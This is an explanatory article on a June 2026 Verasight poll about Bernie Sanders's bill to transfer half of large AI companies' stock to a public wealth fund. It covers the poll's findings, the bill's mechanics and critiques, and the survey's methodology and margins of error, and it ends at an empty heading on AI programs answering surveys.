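# The June 2026 Verasight poll on a public AI wealth fund

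## What did the June 2026 poll find?

On June 18 and 19, 2026, the American survey firm Verasight polled 1,690 adults in the United States about artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the questions covered everyday matters, such as which AI tools people use and how they feel about the technology. Toward the end, Verasight described a bill that would require AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and asked people whether they supported it. Half of the sample, chosen at random, read only that "a Senator" had proposed the bill, and 69% of them supported it. The other half read that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had proposed it, and 64% of them supported it. More people, 89% of the full sample, supported a milder measure that would require AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The figures come from Verasight's *June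 2026 AI Survey* (2026), where the firm posted all of its questions and results.

### Stock, sovereign wealth funds and online panels

Stock, also called equity, is ownership of a company divided into shares, so whoever holds half of the stock owns half of the company. A share may carry a vote on how the company is run and a claim on its profits. Unlike an ordinary tax, the Sanders bill would have companies hand over shares instead of cash, making the American public a major shareholder in them, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

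The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests assets for a country's or state's citizens. Schena (2026), in an essay in Fortune, says such funds invest surplus state revenues for long-term savings and economic stability. Norway and Alaska have well-known examples, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office counts more than 100 worldwide (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Unusually, the fund in the bill would start with stock taken from private companies rather than surplus revenue. Respondents did not need to know any of this, because Verasight's question described a fund that the American public would own instead of using the term.

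Verasight recruited everyone in the June poll by email from its online panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to answer surveys. The firm says the panel includes more than 200,000 Americans. It finds them by post, by text message and online, and pays them in points that they can exchange for money or gift cards.

### Who ran the poll, and for whom

Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, co-founded Verasight in 2020 and is its chief data scientist, according to his profile on the staff directory The Org. He directed the Roper Center, a large archive of opinion polls, from 2015 to 2022. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) quotes Ben Leff, Verasight's chief executive and another co-founder, as seeing an "undeniable desire" in both parties for federal oversight of AI. Verasight (2025) describes itself as nonpartisan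 and says it works for researchers, nonprofits, government agencies and businesses.

None of those clients appears to have ordered this survey. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), a short page on some of the results, lists Verasight as the sponsor, so there is no sign that Sanders, a campaign group or an AI company paid for the stock question. Verasight does have a commercial interest, since a poll that makes the news advertises its services, and its main write-up of the results ends by inviting new clients to get in touch. That interest might well explain why the firm chose a topical subject, but it gives no obvious reason to favor one answer over the other.

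### Timeline

- June 1: Sanders announces the plan in a New York Times op-ed, as the Washington Examiner reports in *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).
- June 18: Sanders introduces the bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Verasight begins polling the same day and finishes on June 19.
- June 29: Verasight publishes its main write-up, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).
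- July 12: CNBC reports the stock-transfer result, and other outlets follow over the next few weeks.
- July 13: Sanders cites the 69% on the social network X and shares the CNBC report, according to a Benzinga story on Webull, *Bernie Sanders Says 69% of Americans Back His Plan for Public Ownership*. Verasight posts shorter pages on parts of the survey.

The poll appears to have run on June 18 and 19, the dates given on the results page and the July pages. One line in the June 29 write-up gives the dates as June 18 to 29, which looks like a mistake.

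When polling began, Sanders's plan had been in the news for two and a half weeks, but the bill itself was at most a day old. Many respondents probably first learned of the proposal from Verasight's one-sentence description.

### The questions

The survey has 17 questions, including two versions of the stock transfer question, of which each person saw only one. The first four cover awareness and use of AI tools. The next three measure how much people agree with nine statements about AI and how anxious or excited they are about its effects in particular areas of life. Later questions cover proposed regulations and specific dangers such as cyberattacks and AI-made weapons, and three are about whether to trust AI companies or the government on safety. Two questions on personal finances come before the stock transfer question. In the last question, people weigh the good and harm done by eight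 industries.

Almost everyone recognized at least one of the eight AI tools listed, while 4% recognized none. Nine in ten had heard of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 83% had heard of Google's Gemini. Verasight then asked the 1,622 people who knew a tool which ones they had used in the past 30 days. Gemini (46%) and ChatGPT (45%) were the most used, followed by Microsoft's Copilot (20%), and 28% had used none. The 28% excludes people who recognized no tool. If they had used none either, which seems safe to assume, about 31% of all adults had used none in that period.

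In the whole sample, 29% said they use AI tools at least once a day and 24% said they never use them. People 65 and over were more likely to say never (34%) than people under 30 (16%).

### Anxiety and excitement

Sixty percent of respondents agreed that they feel anxious about the rise of AI, and 47% agreed that they are excited about the possibilities it brings to their lives. These add up to more than 100%, so some respondents feel both. Forty-one percent thought that AI is having a positive effect on society overall, and far more people strongly disagreed with that (24%) than strongly agreed (7%).

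Respondents were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. Half said AI had made their daily life easier, and 51% felt confident they could keep up with the changes. But 72% expected fewer job opportunities, and 73% saw AI as a threat to human connection and authentic relationships.

(Some of these numbers appear elsewhere one point higher. On its July 13 page Verasight has 61% anxious and 48% excited. The difference is rounding: 39.4% somewhat agreed that they were anxious and 21.2% strongly agreed, which makes 60.6%, while the results page seems to add 39 and 21.)

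In follow-up questions covering six areas, about two-thirds of respondents had at least "some" anxiety about the authenticity of information and media (67%), privacy (66%), and government and political decision-making (64%). Employment came last, at 49%, even though 72% expect fewer jobs. Age probably explains part of the gap. Among people under 30, 59% had some or a great deal of anxiety about employment and job security, compared with 39% of those 65 and over, many of whom have presumably stopped working and so can expect AI to destroy jobs without fearing for their own.

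Excitement also varied by use. Majorities were very or somewhat excited about AI in scientific research (61%) and healthcare (57%), compared with 47% for AI in general. The sample was evenly split on AI for work productivity, and only 40% were excited about AI in art, writing and music.

### AI companies beside other industries

In the last question, Verasight asked whether each of eight types of company does more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of both. 27% said AI companies do more good than harm, and 37% said they do more harm than good. The table combines the "much more" and "somewhat more" answers. Some rows add up to 99% or 101% because of rounding.

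| Type of company | More good than harm | About equal | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and financial institutions | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| AI companies | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Oil and gas companies | 25% | 34% | 40% |
| Social media companies | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Prediction markets (sites for betting on events) | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Casinos | 10% | 30% | 60% |
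| Tobacco companies | 7% | 19% | 75% |

Respondents rated AI companies worse than banks, which more people rated as good than as harmful, but much better than social media companies and far better than tobacco companies. AI companies' ratings were closest to those of oil and gas companies. Many respondents took neither side on AI companies, with as many answering "about equal" as "more harm".

Hostility to AI companies cannot fully explain the 69% support for taking half of their stock. Even if everyone who thinks the companies do more harm than good supported the idea, they would account for only 37 of the 69 percentage points. The other 32 points, close to a third of all adults, would have to come from people who think the companies do at least as much good as harm. Many respondents must therefore have another reason for their support, perhaps the prospect of a share in the profits.

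People under 30 were the least likely age group to say that they never use AI, but they gave AI companies the worst rating. Among them, 21% saw more good than harm and 38% saw more harm than good. People 65 and over were almost evenly split, at 32% and 33%. Support for the stock transfer was also highest among people under 30, at 81% when Verasight left out Sanders's name. The exact figures are rough because each age group is only a fraction of the sample.

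### Earlier surveys and the question of a trend

The poll measured opinion only once, so it cannot show whether support for the stock transfer is rising or falling. Verasight has no earlier results on the transfer for comparison, since it began polling on the day Sanders introduced the bill. Some coverage still suggested that support had grown. The headline of Cawley (2026), *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*, describes a rise, and The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* presents the plan as an idea that sounded radical a year earlier and now has majority support.

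Verasight's surveys suggest that Americans may be growing both more excited and more anxious about AI. *Four in ten feel excited about AI's possibilities* reported that 40% were excited in July and August 2025. The *2026 Predictions Report* (2026) reported that 42% were excited and 56% anxious in December 2025. In the June 2026 poll, 47% were excited and 60% anxious.

The answer choices had changed between polls, which complicates the comparison. In the summer of 2025 respondents could choose "neutral", and 30% did. The December poll may also have offered a middle option, since 56% agreed that they were anxious and 20% disagreed, leaving about a quarter of the sample unaccounted for. In June 2026 Verasight offered two choices for agreeing and two for disagreeing, with no middle option. Everyone who might have said "neutral" had to pick a side or skip the question, which pushes up both agreement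 and disagreement. The share of people who said they were not excited rose from 30% in the summer of 2025 to 53% in June 2026, a far bigger increase than in the share who said they were excited.

Among people who took a side in 2025, about 57% were excited, compared with 47% in June 2026. Leaving out the neutral answers therefore makes excitement appear to have fallen by ten points instead of rising by seven. Neither comparison is reliable, because nobody knows which side the neutral respondents of 2025 would have chosen if pressed.

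A survey from April 2026 is closer in time but no more useful for measuring a trend. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), 48% of 2,840 registered voters said that the benefits of AI outweigh the harms and 52% said the reverse. That survey sampled registered voters rather than adults in general, and this question was about the technology rather than the companies that make it. To measure a trend, Verasight would have to ask a new sample of adults the June questions with the same wording and answer choices.

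## What would the Sanders bill do?

The Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make every large AI company issue enough new stock to give a public fund half of the company. A seven-member commission would control the fund and its votes. Congress could spend up to about 5% of the fund's value each year on payments to Americans and public services. Verasight's respondents read one sentence about the bill, which is 38 pages long.

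The idea came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they proposed that companies making generative AI pay a one-time tax in stock instead of cash. Coy writes in *The Big Disagreement* that Sanders took up the idea after seeing their article.

### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, starting with 2026. The test uses gross receipts, meaning all the money that comes in before costs, so a company could qualify while losing money. Four kinds of business count as AI:

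- **AI data centers:** sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and other sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware needs.
- **AI computing infrastructure:** chips, and equipment containing chips, for use in those data centers or in training and running large-scale models.
- **AI services:** developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).
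- **Advanced robotics:** researching or making machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial work with some independence from human control.

The bill is much broader than the plan first reported in the news. Fortune (2026) described Sanders's June 1 announcement as a proposal to give every American a piece of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The bill would also cover the companies that supply such developers with chips and computing power. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among those affected, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) adds Tesla, Waymo and Dell.

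The definition is vague because the bill covers businesses with activities "related to" any of the four. A company that sells an app running on someone else's model might or might not count as distributing that model. The Treasury would have to settle such cases through regulations.

Companies under common control would count as one, so an owner could not avoid the bill's requirements by splitting a business into companies that each take in less than $200 million. To help the tax authorities find companies that fail to come forward, businesses that buy large amounts of AI products would have to report what they bought and from whom. Sanders's summary, also called *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the reporting threshold at $25 million.

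### Separating AI from everything else

Many of these companies also have businesses outside AI. Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI part only, so the bill would break the companies up. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Federal Trade Commission would have to make each covered company give up all business other than AI. The remaining AI company could not own shares in a non-AI business, lend to it, form a joint venture with it or share directors with it. Only the AI company would owe the tax, which would be due when the separation was complete or at the deadline, whichever came first.

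Ninety days is very little time to divide a company like Microsoft, and it is unclear how to separate its AI business from the rest. Axios compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998, shortly before the two became hard to tell apart. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* similarly argues that AI is now part of almost every service these companies sell, and that a split would cut AI development off from the profits of the older businesses that now fund it. The bill has no rule for dividing a product such as a search engine that uses AI to write some of its answers.

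The bill would also ban any company with non-AI business from "holding" an AI company. It does not define "holding", so it is unclear whether Microsoft could keep its stake in OpenAI or an insurance company could own shares in Nvidia.

### Paying a tax in stock

The company would create new shares and give them to the Treasury, which would pass them to the fund, so nobody would have to hand over shares they already own.

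The bill requires the Treasury to hold 50% of all of a company's shares immediately after the payment, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones. Sanders's phrase, a "50% tax on the stock", could naturally be understood to mean issuing only 50, but that would give the fund a third of the resulting 150 shares.

| Original shares | New shares for the fund | Total shares | Fund's part of the company |
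|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 33% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 100 | 150 | 250 | 60% |

Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent a smaller part of the company. Someone with 10 of the original 100 shares would go from owning 10% of the company to owning 5%. If the company was worth $1,000 and nothing else changed, that person's stake would fall from $100 to $50. This is called dilution, and it has the same effect on owners as giving up half their shares. The company would pay no cash.

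The last row of the table matters because the Treasury would calculate the penalty for underpaying as if the fund's part were 60%. The bill also sets a separate $1 million penalty for failing to file a tax return, which Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, misdescribes as the penalty for failing to pay the tax. A million dollars is very little to companies of this size, so the extra stock owed for underpaying would be the main deterrent.

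Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund, even though Sanders calls the tax "one-time". If the company with 200 shares gave 10 to its staff, it would owe the fund 10 more, and the fund would then own 110 of 220. Axios describes this rule as ceding 50% of the additional equity, which is accurate only if that equity includes the fund's new shares. If the fund received only five shares for every ten issued to others, its stake would fall below half. The bill would also stop a company from reducing what it owes by buying back shares beforehand.

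### Votes and board seats

Many technology companies have several classes of stock, and founders often hold shares with extra votes. The bill would require the new shares to match the existing mix of classes, so the fund would get half of the votes as well as half of the value. That is enough to block any proposal that needs a majority. It is just short of enough to pass one, but some shareholders never vote, so the fund could usually outvote all the others combined.

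A new body called the Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast those votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's approval, choosing from lists that congressional leaders draw up. Five seats would go to people with backgrounds in labor, managing large public funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own stock in a covered company or have worked for one in the previous two years.

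The Senate majority leader would write four of the seven lists and the Speaker of the House the other three. They would consult senior committee members from both parties on five of the lists. A party that controlled the presidency and both chambers would therefore control every nomination, though no more than four members could belong to the same party. Sanders's summary is only partly right to call the lists bipartisan.

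The commission would also put as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even against the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders said commissioners could work to stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told The Center Square "tech oligarchs" would keep control anyway and the government would merely gain a conflict of interest as their regulator.

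### How money would reach the public

The bill would authorize annual spending of 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. No money would leave the fund until Congress also passed a law to appropriate it, and that law could direct the money to individual payments or to health care, education, housing or the environment. The bill does not set an amount per person or entitle anyone to a payment, so Reason goes too far in reporting that every man, woman and child "will receive" money each year.

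The $1,000 comes from Sanders's estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The Center Square gets $1,045, which implies a slightly smaller population. Payments of exactly $1,000 would cost $340 billion, or 4.9% of the fund, and leave at most $10 billion for everything else. Sanders acknowledges the choice between payments and services in his summary, where he has the fund paying for health care, education and housing "eventually", if the companies keep growing.

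### What adds up to $7 trillion?

If half of the covered companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, all of it is worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic are a small part of that. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* describes both companies as planning to sell shares to the public at trillion-dollar valuations. Half of the two companies' stock would give the fund about $1 trillion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $150 a year.

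The other $12 trillion has to come from the chipmakers and the big technology companies. Neither Sanders's press release nor his summary lists the companies behind the estimate. Nvidia, which in October 2025 became the first company worth $5 trillion, must account for a large part of the $12 trillion. The AI businesses of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta probably make up much of the rest.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* values a 50% stake in the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. That implies about $5 trillion for all seven, roughly what Nvidia alone is worth, so the piece probably leaves Nvidia out. Much of the gap between $2.5 trillion and $7 trillion may therefore come from which companies each estimate includes.

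Sanders's figure is plausible only with a broad definition of an AI company. It also depends on valuing assets that nobody has ever traded. Microsoft's AI business, for example, has no share price of its own, and until it did, the Treasury would have to rely on appraisals or similar methods.

The tax could also lower the company values used in the estimate, as the economist Phillip Magness of the Independent Institute argued to The Center Square. Issuing new shares spreads a company's value over more shares without reducing the total, but the total would fall if investors expected the company to earn less with public directors on its board. A 30% drop would leave the fund with $4.9 trillion and cut the 5% payout to about $720 per person.

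Sanders says that the public cannot lose. "We’re not buying it. We’re getting it," he told reporters (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). He is right that the government would have no purchase price to lose, but a crash in AI stocks would hurt people who had come to rely on a yearly payment.

### Where would the cash come from?

The fund would hold stock. According to Roll Call, Sanders said its cash would come from dividends, the part of a company's profits that it pays to shareholders, but acknowledged that many AI companies have no profits yet. When reporters asked what would happen if the companies remained unprofitable, he answered, "We will see what happens."

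Shares of the same class get the same dividend, so for the fund's half to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, or 5% of their total value. OpenAI and Anthropic currently depend on investors' money to cover their losses. If the companies paid out 1%, the fund would get $70 billion, or about $206 per person. The commission could use its votes to press for higher dividends, but half of any increase would go to private shareholders, and the companies would have less to spend on AI.

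The bill leaves unclear whether the fund could sell stock to pay the public. Axios and Roll Call both report that it could not. The bill provides that no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's stock, which could mean that the fund may never sell stock for payouts, or only that Congress may not force it to. No other clause forbids the commission from selling stock as part of its ordinary management. Bearer-Friend and Polcz assume that regular sales are possible and would not weaken the fund's influence, but the claim about influence could hold only for small sales. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year and received no new ones, its 50% stake in each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years.

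The two professors also suggest borrowing against the stock. In their original article they preferred a fund that would keep its shares and raise money this way, according to Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*. This would work as long as the shares gained value faster than the interest built up. In a crash, though, the fund would still owe the debt, and Sanders's assurance that the public cannot lose money would no longer be true. The bill does not mention borrowing by the fund.

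As written, the bill is unlikely to fund payments of $1,000 per person in its early years. Payments could start smaller and grow if the companies become very profitable, or Congress could amend the bill to allow sales or loans.

### Sanders's case for public ownership

Sanders's main argument is that AI is built on the public's work. Companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code, scientific research and online conversations that millions of people produced over generations, mostly without asking or paying them. He concludes that AI is a public resource, like Alaska's oil. "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth," he said in his office's press release.

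Sanders also argues that AI threatens jobs, privacy and mental health, and that the public should have the power to slow it down. An ordinary tax would raise money but would not give the public a vote on what the companies do.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz add a practical reason for collecting the tax in stock. Technology companies often lose money for years before they dominate a market, as Amazon and Uber did, and an income tax collects nothing from them in that time. A tax in stock applies at once and gives the public a share of any later success. The professors also cite a loose precedent. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement in which the facial recognition company Clearview AI gave a 23% stake to the people suing it.

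Critics answer that the argument about collective knowledge would justify taking almost anything. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that houses, cars and refrigerators also rest on knowledge from earlier generations. It adds that if AI companies broke copyright law, the people they wronged should sue for damages, and that a public fund would do nothing for them. Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the comparison with Alaska, arguing that Alaska and Norway filled their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

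The professors reply that AI companies took much more than copyrighted work, including people's conversations, faces and voices. They argue that everyone has an equal claim on these, so a remedy for the whole of society makes more sense than millions of lawsuits. This distinguishes AI from refrigerators to some extent, since a refrigerator maker does not need a copy of everyone's writing.

But the argument fits some of the covered companies much better than others. OpenAI trained its models on the public's work, while Dell sells servers. Dell profits from the demand those models create, but so do electricity companies, and the bill does not tax companies merely for supplying power. The argument also fits poorly with paying only Americans, because Sanders traces AI to the knowledge of humanity.

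### Would it be constitutional?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". A Volokh Conspiracy post argues that stock is private property, that taking half of it still counts as a taking, and that calling the transfer a tax doesn't change this. It cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a building's owner give up a small part of the roof for a cable box. The post adds that a normal tax takes money but leaves owners in charge of their property, whereas Sanders openly wants a say in running the companies.

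The post appeared two weeks before the bill, and the final text is a little harder to attack. The government would tax a company, which would pay in newly issued shares, rather than seize shares from their owners. Bearer-Friend and Polcz conclude that a tax does not have to be paid in cash, relying on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in Chesapeake Bay.

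The oyster case helps with the form of payment but much less with the rest of the problem, because oyster shells carry no votes and giving some up does not dilute anyone's ownership of a business. *Sharing the Algorithm* predicts that owners will sue, calling the dilution a taking, and notes that if the courts agreed, the government would have to pay fair market value. By Sanders's estimate, that would be about $7 trillion, which would defeat the purpose of the bill.

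They also expect a challenge under a different part of the Constitution, which requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax on "AI activity", perhaps because excise taxes are exempt from that rule. That label is open to dispute because two companies with the same AI sales could owe stock worth very different amounts. No court has ruled on a federal tax like this one, so the outcome is hard to predict.

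### Would investors stay away?

The R Street Institute argues that the bill would leave AI companies short of money. Its explanation is partly mistaken because it treats the transfer as a tax on gross receipts that would use up cash the companies need for research. Receipts only determine which companies must make the transfer, which would not immediately reduce their cash.

The trouble would come when the company next needed to raise money. Suppose it is worth $2,000, the fund owns half, and investors put in another $200 by buying new shares. The company is now worth $2,200. It must give the fund an equal number of new shares, so the fund still owns half, or $1,100. Private owners have put in $200, but their shares are worth only $100 more. The fund has gained the other $100 without paying anything.

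The rule on new shares would act as a permanent 50% charge on money that companies raise by selling stock. Investors would expect it and offer less for the shares. Companies could borrow instead, since loans do not count as stock, but lenders are wary of businesses that lose money. Paying staff in stock, which is common in the industry, would also cost existing owners more.

Windfall Trust, which follows research on the economics of AI, warns that a government that has taken shares once might do so again, and that investors could leave before it does. The bill does not rule out a second tax or a higher rate.

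In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz call any forecast about investment speculative, but they think enthusiasm for AI is probably strong enough to survive the tax. They also mention an argument that tax policy already subsidizes AI heavily, so taxing it more would only restore balance. These replies are reasonable for a small tax but weaker for a 50% rate, and Windfall Trust notes that the professors themselves see a trade-off between a higher rate and private investment. Bearer-Friend and Polcz later added that companies should prefer a clear law to unpredictable deals with the White House. That may well be true of a milder law than this one.

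### Could companies move abroad?

Magness also warned that technology companies can move easily, and that those that stay would be at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Sanders's bill is meant to prevent such moves. The tax code would treat a foreign buyer of an American AI company as American if the AI company's old shareholders ended up with more than half of the buyer, or if the buyer's managers stayed mainly in the United States and it kept significant business there. Having at least 25% of its staff, payroll, assets or income in the country would count as significant. Companies with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt.

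These rules should stop a company from avoiding the tax through paperwork alone, but they would do much less about new companies. A founder who expects to succeed could start in London or Toronto, and investors could fund foreign developers from the beginning. The tax covers "any corporation or partnership", which read literally might include foreign companies, but it is hard to see how the US government could force a Taiwanese chipmaker to issue shares to the Treasury.

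### What about startups?

Sanders's summary emphasizes that the tax is for the largest companies, and the threshold of $200 million a year is far more than most startups take in. But the tax doesn't rise gradually with revenue. A company that took in $199 million from AI would owe nothing, while at $201 million it would owe half the company. Since the owners would keep only half, passing $200 million would make them better off only if it more than doubled the company's value.

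A startup close to the threshold might turn customers away or delay a product to stay below it. It might also sell itself for cash to a larger AI company that had already given the fund its half. That would leave the industry with fewer competitors, although fair competition is one of the commission's goals. The rule on common control blocks only the simplest way to avoid the threshold, which is to divide the business on paper. Investors would also pay less from the start for any startup they expected to cross the threshold.

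The bill offers small companies some protection, because selling AI models counts only if the models took a lot of computing power to train. A business selling smaller models could grow well past $200 million without owing anything, unless it also ran large data centers or made chips or robots. Congress could reduce the problem at the $200 million threshold by phasing the tax in, for example from 5% to 50% as a company grows. The current text has no such schedule and does not raise the threshold with inflation.

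### Where the bill stands

The U.S. Senate's official record, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), lists the bill as S. 4825, introduced on June 18. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Finance the same day. Sanders had no cosponsors at the time, though he said he was talking to other senators. BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), links to a copy of the text dated July 2 and lists a single sponsor and no action after the referral.

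S. 4825 appears to have had no hearing, vote or revised version by early December 2026. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a different bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). S. 4825 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

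## How was the survey carried out, and how precise is it?

Verasight surveyed 1,690 panel members and weighted their answers to match the adult population. It gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, which applies to the questions everyone answered. Only 849 people saw the question that produced the 69% figure, so the margin for that result is about 4 points. Both margins cover random sampling error, but not fake respondents or differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't.

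### Recruitment and checks

Verasight chooses people at random when it recruits panel members by post or text message, which is the traditional ideal in polling. Its online advertising is less random because it reaches people according to what they do on the internet. Verasight's *Better data starts with better recruitment* describes this mixture as a hybrid of probability and non-probability sampling. Verasight's method statement for June does not give the number of respondents from each source.

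To join Verasight's panel, a person has to answer a text message on a mobile phone registered with a major US carrier. Verasight rejects internet phone numbers, which are easier to get in bulk. It rewards people for every survey it invites them to, so they have no reason to lie to qualify. Panelists can take only a few surveys a week, according to Verasight, which makes it hard to answer surveys for a living.

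During the June survey, Verasight used Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which checks for signs that a visitor is a program. Afterward it removed duplicates and anyone who failed attention checks (questions that test whether someone is reading), gave the same answer all the way down a list, or finished in less than 30% of the median time. The statement doesn't include the number of people Verasight invited or removed, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate.

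### Weighting

Some groups answer surveys more readily than others, and weighting corrects for this. If people under 30 were 20% of adults but only 10% of a sample, each of their answers would count about twice as much as the average answer.

Verasight weighted the June sample to match the May 2026 Current Population Survey, a large government survey, on age, race and ethnicity, sex, income, education, region and whether people live in a metropolitan area. It also weighted the sample on 2024 vote and party identification, using a three-year average from Pew Research Center's benchmark surveys. The political weights probably matter most for the stock question, since a sample with too many Democrats could easily exaggerate support for a Sanders bill.

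But people do not always report their past votes accurately. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, argue that some people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and now dislike his record say they didn't vote for him. Those who still report voting for him are more loyal than Trump's voters as a whole. When a pollster weights them up to Trump's actual share of the vote, loyal supporters count for too much. Using only Verasight data, they estimate that this makes polls of House races understate Democrats by about 1 point. If the June survey had the same problem, it probably understated support for the stock transfer slightly, assuming loyal Trump supporters like the idea less than disillusioned ones do.

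### The margin of error

Verasight's margin is for 95% confidence. If the firm could repeat the poll many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 2.8 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share who gave an answer. Pollsters usually set *p* to 0.5, which gives the largest margin. With 1,690 people, the result is 2.4 points.

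Weighting makes the stated margin of 2.8 points larger than the 2.38 points expected from a simple random sample of the same size. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so chance has more effect. The design effect measures how much weighting raises the variance, which is proportional to the square of the margin of error. Here it is (2.8 ÷ 2.38)², or about 1.38, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,225 people. Verasight (2026) reports design effects of 1.12 to 1.33 for its 2025 polls of four states and cities, so the June sample seems to have needed somewhat more correction.

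Verasight did not publish separate margins of error for the two versions of the stock question, so those in the table are estimates that assume the same design effect in each half of the sample. The estimate in the last row is rougher because it also assumes that a fifth of the first half was under 30.

| Group | People | Margin before weighting | Margin after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 1,690 | 2.4 points | 2.8 points |
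| Read "a Senator" (69% support) | 849 | 3.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Read Sanders's name (64% support) | 841 | 3.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Under 30, read "a Senator" (81% support) | about 170 | 7.5 points | 8.8 points |

The range is therefore about 65% to 73% for the 69% result and about 60% to 68% for the 64% result. Both ranges are well above half. They overlap, but the overlap alone doesn't show whether Sanders's name made a difference. The margin of error is smaller for results further from 50% and for questions the whole sample answered, so it is only about 1.8 points for the 89% who supported publishing safety tests.

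All these figures come from a formula for random samples, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. Verasight applied it to a panel recruited partly through advertising, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Who joins, and who answers within two days

Everyone in the survey had an email address, a mobile phone and enough interest in surveys to join a panel. People who rarely go online had little chance of taking part, and they probably use AI less than others. Verasight did not weight by internet use. The survey was also open for only two days, a Thursday and the Juneteenth holiday, so people who check their email often were more likely to take part.

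Random recruitment does not remove these problems. Pew Research Center recruits its American Trends Panel entirely at random, and it surveyed 3,488 members between June 22 and 28. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of the members invited to the survey took part. The response rate was 3% when it included everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it.

Random recruitment does seem to help, though. Pew Research Center (2023) compared panels recruited at random with opt-in samples, made up of people who signed up online. It checked both against reliable figures for 28 benchmarks, such as smoking habits. For each benchmark, Pew averaged the gap between the survey and the known figure across all answer categories. The opt-in samples were twice as far off as the randomly recruited panels.

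Verasight's panel is partly random and partly opt-in, so one might expect its accuracy to fall between those of the two types. Enns, Goranson and colleagues describe how the firm repeated Pew's exercise with 4,047 of its own respondents. Verasight says its sample was more accurate than every nonprobability sample in Pew's study. That is encouraging, but the claim doesn't cover the random panels, and the test ran for eight days instead of two.

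Survey firms disagree about how much random recruitment still matters. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that it is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. Raynes, in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, says research widely supports its advantage. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, and Raynes writes for Gallup, which runs a random panel, so both sides have a commercial interest. Pew has an interest too, but its error measurements are better evidence than either general claim.

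None of this casts doubt on the finding that a majority chose "support", because Verasight would have had to overstate support by 19 points for the true figure to be 50%.

### Can AI programs answer surveys?

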